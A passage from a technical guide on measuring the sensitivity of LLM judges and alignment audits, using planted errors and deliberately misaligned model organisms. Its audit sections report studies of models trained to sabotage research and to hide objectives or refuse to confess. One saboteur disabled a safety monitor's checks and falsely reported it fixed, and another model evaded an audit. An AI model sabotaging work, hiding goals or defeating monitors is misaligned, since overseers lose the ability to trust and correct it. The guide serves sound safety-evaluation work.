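| Ask for specific checks | Longer answers and more work on prompts | More false alarms, since every check can raise one |
| Add rules that a program applies | Engineering time and upkeep | Flagging acceptable work that breaks a rigid rule |
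| Combine several judges | Another model call for each judge | Outvoting the few judges that catch a hard error |
| Change the model | Often a higher price, and new cut-offs | Blind spots that the old model did not have |

The evaluator should make one change at a time and rerun the same faulty items, clean twins and harmless edits after each. The items held back from tuning are for the final measurement.

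### Showing the judge the evidence

Ghafouri measured how evidence affects judges of medical-record agents. The agents worked in MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital system where they look up test results and order drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri collected 193 clean runs by keeping those that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and adding scripted runs where good ones were scarce. To make the faulty runs, Ghafouri planted one error in each of 416 copies, using eight types of error.

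Six open-weight models judged every run with four different views. These are their average results when told to check each step:

| What the judge sees | Clean runs flagged | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the agent's actions | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Also the record system's responses | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
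| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

When the judges saw only the answer, they could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. They flagged even more clean runs (56%) when asked for an overall assessment instead. Seeing the actions helped, but the judges still flagged 39% of clean runs, perhaps because they could see an order but not the test result that justified it. Adding the system's responses cut false alarms to 7% and raised overall Δ by 0.39.

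Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not help. Overall Δ was 0.75 with the full run, about the same as without the reasoning, and Δ on misreported values fell by 0.18, to 0.45. The reasoning may make a false value look established, although Ghafouri did not test this explanation. For these judges, leaving the reasoning out would save money and catch more misreported values.

### Which evidence helps

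*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho (2026), compared judges with and without the source material on seven public datasets. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, it tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587. With the document, it was between 0.775 and 0.795, so the weakest judge with the document easily beat the strongest without it.

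Many teams have a reference answer on file and might give the judge that instead of the source. On news summaries, this did not work:

| Shown beside the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| A reference summary | About 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Both | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

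An article has many acceptable summaries, so a correct sentence may have no counterpart in the reference summary. The judge then tends to flag the sentence as unsupported, even when the judge also has the article. The reference did help on questions with a single correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.645 with neither.

Irrelevant material can be worse than none. Giving the judge passages from a different item raised its false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer on answers written from retrieved passages, while the right passages reduced them to 7.5. (These counts are high because they combine complaints from three runs.) Giving the judge only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, preserved 98% of the sensitivity it had with the whole source, with slightly more false complaints.

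Relevant but incomplete evidence can make a judge miss errors it would otherwise catch. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with answers that cite internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new standards. When they also had a correct record of which standards had been replaced, they caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would have done.

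The researchers then deleted half the record's entries, which left 24 replaced standards listed as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of those 24 errors from the documents alone, but only one when it was also given the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had missed because of the record. But false alarms also returned for standards that a newer document had updated without replacing. A team that gives its judge a database should therefore include some controls where the database is missing the relevant entry.

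Kumar and colleagues also found cases where even the correct source failed to help. They wrote down 83 testable predictions before the experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. The record is in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm the dates. The broad comparisons between judges with and without the source mostly held up, but most of the numerical predictions failed, including every attempt to use information theory to predict which individual items would benefit.

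Giving the judge more text did not always help. Showing it the English original lowered the share of errors it found by 7 percentage points in German translations and 11 points in Russian ones. On dialogues and long summaries, seeing the source made almost no difference. Having the judge restate a long source before judging reduced balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665. Hiding the question from a judge without the source raised its balanced accuracy by 0.145, although the researchers had expected it to do worse. They suspect that the question had led the judge to compare the answer with its own guess.

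### When a system acts on an uninformed judge's feedback

Missing evidence does more damage when a system revises its work in response to the judge. Kumar and colleagues had small models revise their own answers once, using different kinds of feedback. Programs, in some cases with a small language-checking model, then scored the results:

| Feedback | Instructions followed | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
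|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source or task requirements | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| "Revise", with no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge with that material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Correct report from a program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The uninformed judge made the system worse on instructions and questions. The drop on arithmetic was within noise. On instructions, the judge's feedback led the system to fix 90 requirements and break 331. The judge had wrongly flagged over half of the broken ones, and the rest broke as a side effect of other edits.

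Judging instruction-following was unusually hard for this judge because it saw only the response. In a more realistic follow-up, the researchers hid only requirements such as format and length, as if they were in a separate system prompt. The share of instructions followed still fell by 8 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, uninformed feedback again lowered all three scores, while informed feedback raised them by 6 to 16 points. Informed feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the original judge, had helped much less.

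### Asking for specific checks

A judge can fail to use the evidence it is given. Telling it to check every step helped in Mohammadi's support-desk test, but instructions mattered much less in Ghafouri's study. When the judge saw the full run in that study, overall Δ was about 0.77 for a general assessment, 0.75 for a check of each step and 0.78 for a clinical safety checklist. Evaluators therefore need to test whether new instructions help.

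The most useful checks require the judge to cite evidence. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, while sensitivity fell by only half a point. Stating exactly what the answer had to do also reduced false complaints. A general list of 25 error types worked less well, raising sensitivity by 7.7 points but the false-alarm rate by 19.

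Each extra check adds false alarms because it is another chance to flag good work. If a judge makes ten independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 2%, it will flag about 18% of clean items. *PROBE* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a judge checked whether agents had complied with four policies. The judge caught 38 of the 42 violations that human reviewers identified, but also flagged 121 of the 165 cases they had cleared.

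Sometimes a judge finds the error and passes the work anyway. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a run safe. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the medical record. To address this, the judge could list each reported value beside the value in the record, and a program could flag any mismatch. This resembles the fact-by-fact checks for omissions, but Ghafouri did not test it.

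The evaluator can use a method from *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) to measure how often the judge misses a conflict and how often it detects one but ignores it. The evaluator shows the judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without its earlier verdict or any mention of verification. If the judge then describes the conflict, the problem is probably in how it reaches a verdict, and more evidence is unlikely to help.

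### Adding rules that a program applies

Ghafouri's comparison of evaluators shows how much rules can add. The benchmark's grader compares answers and orders with a reference solution, while the rule checker uses the full medical record to verify details such as the patient's identity, the dose and whether the agent looked up a required test result. The judges received the full run.

| Planted fault (number) | Grader | Rule checker | Average judge | Majority of six judges | Checker or majority |
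|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient (60) | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten (18) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit (60) | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Test result ignored (60) | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped (38) | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value (60) | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% | About 80% |
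| Action reported but not taken (60) | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code (60) | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| All faults (416) | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% | 97% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check because the final order was still right. The rule checker caught all 38 but none of the wrong codes, which the judges caught easily. The checker alone caught fewer faults than the judges, but flagging a run when either the checker or a majority of judges flagged it caught 97% of all faults. The faults this combination missed were all misreported values.

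The grader and the rule checker together would have caught every fault without an LLM judge. But the grader needs a reference solution, which a hospital would not have for a new patient, while the rule checker and LLM judges can be used together without one.

The 97% also lacks a proper false-alarm rate. Ghafouri used only clean runs that had already passed the checker, so its false-alarm rate on them had to be zero. The unmodified runs give better evidence. Of the 587 that the grader had accepted, the checker flagged nine. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the test result that justified this. These look like real lapses. However, Ghafouri designed both the faults and the rules, so the checker may catch a smaller share of the faults that occur in real use.

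Programs have also beaten LLM judges on computer-use tasks. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hard-coded checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for an LLM judge. Part of the advantage came from better evidence, because the checks read the application's exact state while the judge worked from screenshots. In *ARE* (2025), a structured verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 agent runs, compared with 72% for an LLM judge alone. The paper's figures imply that this judge caught only about two thirds of the failed runs.

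A rule can look perfect on the controls and still be too strict for real work. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. An extra rule requiring a set order of steps caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types, with no false alarms on the clean runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. The clean runs all came from one script, so they didn't test the rule on an agent that did the steps in a different order. Before adding such a rule, someone has to decide whether the order matters.

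Models are also unreliable at judging which criteria a rule can check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested them on 73 criteria for an agent that handles credit decisions, and 24 of those criteria required judgement. Every model tended to overstate what rules could check. Writing the rule and running it on the controls is safer than asking a model.

A small entailment model, which checks only whether one statement follows from another, can help detect errors in written answers. Kumar and colleagues combined many such checks into a graph linking each claim to its evidence. On answers based on retrieved passages, the graph found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the informed LLM judge, and raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. But it failed on summaries, flagging 92% of the correct ones because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

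### Combining judges

Six judges cost about six times as much as one, and in Ghafouri's study they raised Δ only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85. The gain was small because the judges tended to miss the same faults. Each judge missed 16% of the faults on average. A majority vote would have missed at most about 6% if the misses had been independent, but it missed 13%.

Voting even reduced detection of misreported values, the hardest type of fault to catch. Individual judges caught 49% of them on average, but the majority vote caught only 35%, because the judges that detected an error were often outvoted. Flagging a run when at least two judges report an error would recover some of these cases but would also cause more false alarms.

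Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the overlap as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges built from five small open models, the correlation was about 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

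Adding weaker judges to a panel can make it more independent without improving its verdicts. A mixed panel of 11 frontier and open-weight judges had an effective number of 3.8 independent judges. Its majority was right on 91.5% of one benchmark's pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges, but it did better on a set of safety comparisons (71.3% against 68.0%).

The best single judge may also beat the panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. On one dataset the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, and on two others the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. People often disagree on these questions too, so some of the apparent shared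 errors may reflect disputed labels.

Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by JEV, the judge that returns verdicts without explanations. LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Some of the labels used to count these answers as wrong are open to dispute.

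Running the same judge several times adds even less, as the results for Mohammadi's three-vote judge show. Before using a panel, an evaluator can run each candidate judge on the controls and count how many of the current judge's misses it catches. A candidate that catches few of them adds little, however accurate it is on its own.

### Changing the model

In Ghafouri's test, a judge trained for the subject did worse than a general one. MedGemma 27B, a medically tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, had a Δ of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the general model. Both flagged 3% of clean runs, so the difference came from missed faults. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

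The study does not establish why. Medical tuning may improve a model's medical knowledge without improving its ability to compare an order with a patient's record, and may even weaken that ability. Nine overdoses and one pair of models are too little evidence against medical tuning in general, but they are a good reason to test a specialised judge on the most dangerous errors before relying on it.

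Specialised judges can also be too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated verifiers, reports that specialised ones are more accurate than general models but reject valid answers in unexpected forms. One mathematics model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

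## Testing whole-model audits with deliberately misaligned models

An alignment audit searches a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or sabotaging certain kinds of work. AI agents now do much of the searching. In a typical automated audit, one model invents situations and plays the user, the model under test responds, and a judge scores the transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. A person or another model then summarises the scores.

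If the audit reports no serious misalignment, the model may be safe, or the audit may have failed. The audit may never have created the situation in which the model misbehaves, the judge may have passed the transcript in which it did, or the summary may have left out the judge's warning. This result is therefore a clean baseline, like 200 passes from a judge that nobody has tested on bad answers.

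To measure an audit's sensitivity, researchers deliberately train models to have a known flaw. These are called model organisms. Benign models, ideally trained the same way except for the flaw, serve as clean controls. Because each control is a whole model rather than a single answer, most tests have only a handful of controls.

### A clean result without known-bad models

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, that found no sabotage of AI safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as writing training data or choosing monitors for another model. A second model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's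 commands.

The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four. LLM judges flagged some runs, but when people reviewed a subset of these, every flag was a false alarm. Without confirmed sabotage, the judges were hard to tune, so the researchers relied on manual review. Checking flagged runs can reveal false alarms but not missed sabotage, so the judges' sensitivity is still unknown.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of not being caught, and that their scenarios covered only some of the ways a model could do harm. Two of the Claude models also often refused the safety tasks, which isn't sabotage but leaves open what they would have done if they had accepted the work. AISI's summary of the results for the three Claude models, *Investigating models for misalignment*, calls them "encouraging initial evidence", and the results can't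 support a much stronger claim.

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a later test of four newer Claude models on 297 scenarios. AISI again found no unprompted sabotage and attributed the judge's few flags to judge errors. It also gave the models transcripts in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. These results show that the evaluation can detect sabotage, but not what share it catches, because nobody planted a known number of cases.

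### A game with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test of auditors on a model with a known flaw. The researchers wanted Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the models that rate answers during training. They invented 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in any recipe, and used model-written documents to teach Haiku that reward models have them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. Haiku also exploited the other five, which suggests that it was pursuing high scores in general rather than repeating 47 separate habits. At first Haiku readily admitted to this objective, so the researchers also trained it to keep the objective secret.

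Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After some open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three teams succeeded, all by finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

The fastest team found the documents after one researcher had spent 90 minutes using an interpretability tool, which links a model's internal activity to recognisable concepts. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about unintended AI behaviour worked equally well. The three successful teams might do less well on a real flaw, because there might not be a set of documents that explains it.

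The game also had no benign model, and the teams knew that something was wrong with the one they were given. It therefore tested whether they could diagnose a flaw, but could not measure how often they would report a flaw in a benign model.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

In January 2026, Anthropic ran a test with both kinds of control, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal code, and used it as one of two benign models. The other had further training on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave.

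To make the three saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and collected its responses to real internal requests. They then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning, and trained on what was left. The instruction was to sabotage subtly in two cases and to do as much damage as possible in the third. The researchers also trained one of the subtle saboteurs on documents that gave it a motive. They call all three overt because none was trained to hide its sabotage from an audit.

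The audit used the same settings as Anthropic's audits of new models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, the researcher who reviews Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor. It disabled the monitor's checks for misalignment and reported that the problem was fixed.

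On its own, the automated agent exposed only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. For the other two, the judge had flagged individual transcripts almost every time, but the overall summary didn't mention them, and the average scores were no worse than the benign models'. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Averaging had hidden the sabotage, much as it hid single omissions in the clinical notes.

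If the agent instead raised an alarm whenever any transcript looked bad enough, it might well have flagged one of the benign models too, because that model had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Bowman looked for other examples of clear sabotage by that model but could not substantiate any.

Five models are enough to show that the audit can work, but too few to estimate how often it does. Coin tosses would classify all five correctly only one time in 32. The audit caught all three misaligned models, but the exact 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 29% to 100%. It raised no false alarms on the two benign models, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 84%. These intervals understate the uncertainty, because one person did all the classifying and all five models were derived from the same original model.

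The test was easier than a real audit in some ways. The auditor knew he was looking for sabotage, and the saboteurs also misbehaved on some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. But the test was made harder by the two benign models, which both behaved worse than the released Sonnet 4.5. If they had behaved as well, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs.

Treutlein and colleagues expect much more trouble auditing a model that does only slightly poor work. Each instance would look like an honest mistake, so no single transcript would prove anything. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, and the researchers have not seen their automated agents do this effectively.

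### AuditBench: 56 models that rarely confess

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of known-bad models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each to show one of 14 behaviours. These include flattering users, inventing citations, quietly favouring Russia's interests, and writing code that passes its tests without solving the problem.

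Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour by varying two parts of the training. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and others from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate answers that don't reveal the behaviour or by also penalising answers that do. They report that before this second stage, models confessed on about 9% of test prompts if they had learned from conversations and about 51% if they had learned from documents. Training with penalties reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

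An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An LLM classifier counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. These runs cover only 14 behaviours in one original model, so they are not independent trials.

The scoring also has no equivalent of a false-alarm rate. Nine wrong guesses carry no penalty, and none of the 56 models is benign. An agent that always guessed common faults, such as flattery and agreeing with users, would sometimes succeed without investigating. To correct for this, an evaluator could run the agent on Llama without an implanted behaviour and count how often its guesses match each of the 14 implanted behaviours. Subtracting that rate would give a figure comparable to Δ. The classifier is also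 a judge, so it needs its own controls.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Supplying the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
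| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

Writing the user's messages or continuing plain text takes a model out of its usual role as an assistant, where it may reveal what it has learned not to say. Supplying the first words of an answer leaves the model in that role but can lead it into a reply it would otherwise avoid. All three methods made almost no difference when the agent had to write the prompts itself (34.5% to 35.0%). In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never used it. The gains came when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

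A tool can also make an audit worse. The honesty method led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads. With the Petri transcripts, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But its success on a behaviour related to animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37, because it relied on the transcripts and explored less on its own. Audit results therefore need a breakdown by type of flaw, just as a judge's results do.

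The method used to train the behaviour into the models affected the results at least as much as the choice of tool. On models trained on documents and then trained to imitate answers that reveal nothing, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs averaged over all the tools, and in 86.6% with the tool for continuing plain text. On models trained on conversations and then penalised for confessing, the average was only 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A team that tested the plain-text tool only on the first group would greatly overestimate how well it works on the second.

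Nobody knows which of these training methods produces models most like a frontier model with a real flaw, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

### What Anthropic's audits have missed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, records how the company's auditing methods have performed on model organisms, including in the two tests described above.

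| Known-bad models | Auditor | Detected | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with a hidden objective | Four human teams | By three teams | None |
| Ten with instructions to behave oddly | Automated agent alone | 7 of 10 | None reported |
| Four with subtle misalignment from realistic training | Automated audit, then a brief human review | 4 of 4 | Four, all with some concerning behaviour |
| Three overt saboteurs | Human with an automated agent | 3 of 3 | Two, neither flagged |
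| One with a strategy for evading audits | Alignment audit | 0 of 1 | None reported |

Anthropic says the auditing succeeded in every exercise before the last. That is fair if each exercise counts as one result, but the agent working alone missed three of the ten models with odd instructions. One of those three deliberately underperformed on research tasks, which an auditor could mistake for a lack of ability. Anthropic considers that miss relevant to the risks it worries about most.

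The third row shows why clean models are useful. The human reviewer found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned models, but also found less concerning behaviour in all four baselines. An auditor who flagged every model with any concerning behaviour would have flagged all eight, giving a Δ of zero. The automated audit separated the two groups by scoring each misaligned model as worse than its baseline.

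In the most recent exercise, the flawed model introduced bugs into code, but only under conditions that the audit did not create. Anthropic chose this behaviour because it would be hard to detect. The audit missed it, but the company's monitoring of models in use detected it, and its checks on training data caught the data that caused it. Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its view that an audit may overlook behaviour that rarely or never appears in the situations it tests.

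The commentator thezvi goes further in *Claude Mythos*, concluding that a model which arrived at a fairly simple strategy during training could pass every evaluation. One missed model shows that such a strategy can defeat this audit, but two of Anthropic's other checks worked, so it doesn't show that the strategy would defeat them all.

Anthropic also tested part of its monitoring with known-bad controls. It added five transcripts to a day's ordinary traffic, all from an internal exercise in which people had imitated a misbehaving model. The stage that selects cases for human attention picked out four of them. Five transcripts is a small sample, but unlike the other exercises, this one tests whether a warning still reaches a person when there are thousands of harmless records.

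Companies publish the results of these audits in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In September 2026, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reported that the model did slightly worse than a Claude Opus model on overall misaligned behaviour in the automated audit. Such scores are useful for comparing models, but Treutlein and colleagues warn that the absolute values mean little because they depend on an arbitrary and deliberately hostile mix of prompts.

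### Finding the smallest detectable flaw

Auditing a single model organism shows only whether the audit can detect a flaw of one strength. An evaluator can learn more by training a series of models with the same flaw at different strengths. For example, one model might wrongly agree with users in 5% of relevant conversations and another in 50%. The evaluator then audits each model several times and plots the share of audits that detect the flaw against the flaw's strength. This detection curve shows the weakest flaw that the audit finds reliably, say nine times in ten.

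A simple calculation shows roughly what to expect. Suppose a model shows the flaw in a share q of relevant conversations, the judge catches it with sensitivity s, and the audit includes n such conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one correct flag is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

With 200 relevant conversations and a sensitivity of 50%, this gives:

| Conversations that show the flaw | Chance of at least one correct flag |
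|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 5% | 99% |

The chance reaches 90% when the flaw appears in about 2.3% of conversations. A clean result from this audit would be fairly good evidence against a flaw that appears in one conversation in 20, but almost no evidence against one that appears in one in 1,000.

The true curve could be lower, because a correct flag is useful only if someone acts on it. In the January test, the automated agent lost such flags when it summarised the transcripts. The test also needs benign models to measure the audit's false-alarm rate, which is the curve's height at zero strength. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 200 conversations with a benign model. A single flag is therefore not proof of misalignment, and someone has to read the flagged transcripts.

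The strength on the curve should be the rate at which the finished model misbehaves, which the evaluator has to measure separately. The share of bad examples in the training data can't replace this measurement, because a model may pick up a flaw more or less strongly than expected from that share. Each type of flaw also needs its own curve, because some flaws appear only in rare situations. If such a situation doesn't arise in any of the 200 conversations, the audit will miss the flaw, however often the model misbehaves in that situation.

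The main obstacle is the cost of training enough models. Testing five strengths with four models at each would require 20 models for one type of flaw, and even if the audit caught all four at some strength, the exact interval for its sensitivity there would start at 40%. None of the exercises above varied the strength of one flaw like this. AuditBench gives a hint of what the curve might look like, since the agent easily found behaviours that appear in nearly every answer, such as flattery, but often missed those that depend on context.

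### Whether the controls resemble real misalignment

Planted flaws in models, like planted errors in answers, may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their models narrowly on a single behaviour, and cite earlier work showing that such training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training might leave no such trace. Treutlein and colleagues likewise suspect that some of the incriminating statements from their saboteur models were a by-product of how the models were created, though the auditor also found plain sabotage by all three models.

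If planted flaws are easier to detect than accidental ones, missing a planted flaw is stronger evidence about an audit than catching one. More realistic controls reduce this problem. The four subtly misaligned models in Anthropic's record came from variants of its normal training process, so they are better stand-ins for an accident in training than models that learned sabotage from examples.

A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. To make their simulation more realistic, Souly and colleagues copied the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could tell the simulation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable because the tasks were unusual. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without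 step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. These rates don't show how often the models suspected a test without mentioning it, or whether the suspicion changed what they did.

Anthropic tried to measure how Mythos Preview's behaviour changes when it suspects a test by suppressing the internal activity that corresponds to that suspicion. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic has no direct evidence that this method would expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. It relies more on monitored use inside the company, where the situations are real but less varied than in an audit, with fewer extreme cases.

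Most model organisms misbehave whether or not they recognise a test, so an audit's sensitivity to them is weak evidence of its sensitivity to a model that behaves well whenever it suspects one. Treutlein and colleagues propose making saboteurs that notice when a transcript is artificial. Researchers could use these models and benign counterparts to measure how much sensitivity an audit loses when the model recognises the test, and whether methods like Anthropic's recover any of it.

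## Reporting a judge's sensitivity and repeating the test

An evaluator who has measured a judge's sensitivity should publish it beside the judge's results, because readers can't work it out from the results alone. The figure describes one judge, with one prompt, on one kind of material, so it goes out of date when any of these changes.

### How often researchers check their judges

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract details from 14,171 papers at four language-processing conferences. They analysed the 3,334 papers on generating text such as summaries, translations and dialogue. Of these, 679 used LLM judges, and 254 of the 679 (37%) compared the judge with human ratings. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a judge and 16% validated one. Another 179 papers had both human and LLM ratings but reported no comparison, although about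 three quarters of them had rated at least one quality both ways. These counts are approximate, because human readers and the model agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper made the comparison, in a sample of 90 papers.

Researchers usually correlate the judge's scores with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the two sets of scores may not measure the same thing. Their example is SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries that people rated for fluency and other qualities. Of three papers that tested judges on it, one used the benchmark's definition of fluency but mixed it up with "disfluency", a speech disorder. Another gave its own definition, and the third gave none. The human raters scored five summaries at a time on a five-point scale, while the judges saw one or two at a time and used scales of up to 100 points.

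*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) adds that researchers rarely justify the size of their validation samples, and that they discard the human ratings once the judge passes.

Checks are also limited in healthcare, where a missed error can injure someone. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies. Thirteen involved no human experts in validation, and the other 36 used a median of three. No study tested whether its judge stayed accurate over time or assessed "severity calibration", which the review defines as a test on known errors of varying severity.

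That zero is the nearest thing to a count of known-bad controls, but a study could have planted errors without grading their severity. There appears to be no published count of how many evaluations measure their judge's sensitivity. Counting the experiments that plant errors wouldn't provide one, because most of them were designed to study judges and are not a sample of ordinary evaluations.

### A minimum report

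| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model, exact version, provider, settings and dates of use |
| Prompt | Full text, grading criteria and the cut-off for a flag |
| View | What the judge saw, and what it did not see |
| Controls | Where the errors came from, who checked them and how hard they were |
| Sensitivity | Errors caught and errors planted for each type, with intervals |
| False alarms | Clean twins flagged, out of how many |
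| Harmless edits | Harmless edits flagged, out of how many |
| Pass rate | The raw rate and the corrected one, with an interval |
| Gaps | Types of error that nobody tested |

Researchers are most likely to leave out the details that take some effort to report. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an audit of 159 medical papers on language models, in which 97% named the model version, but only 49% gave the exact prompt and 51% gave the date of the queries. Those papers were not about judges, but 40% of the studies in Li and colleagues' review also did not report their prompt templates.

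The harmless-edit result belongs next to the sensitivity because neither can be inferred from the other. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), judges scored 0.945 for staying stable under irrelevant changes but 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. Repeating the same item can't replace testing harmless edits. When Hassell and colleagues had the small model Gemma 3 4B compare pairs of answers, it changed fewer than 0.5% of its verdicts on a second run but 14% to 16% after harmless edits.

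Suppose a company reports that "the judge flagged 0 of 100 outputs". The outputs are summaries of supplier emails, and the judge is the one from the invented example of error types, which caught most wrong amounts but few missing conditions. A complete statement could read:

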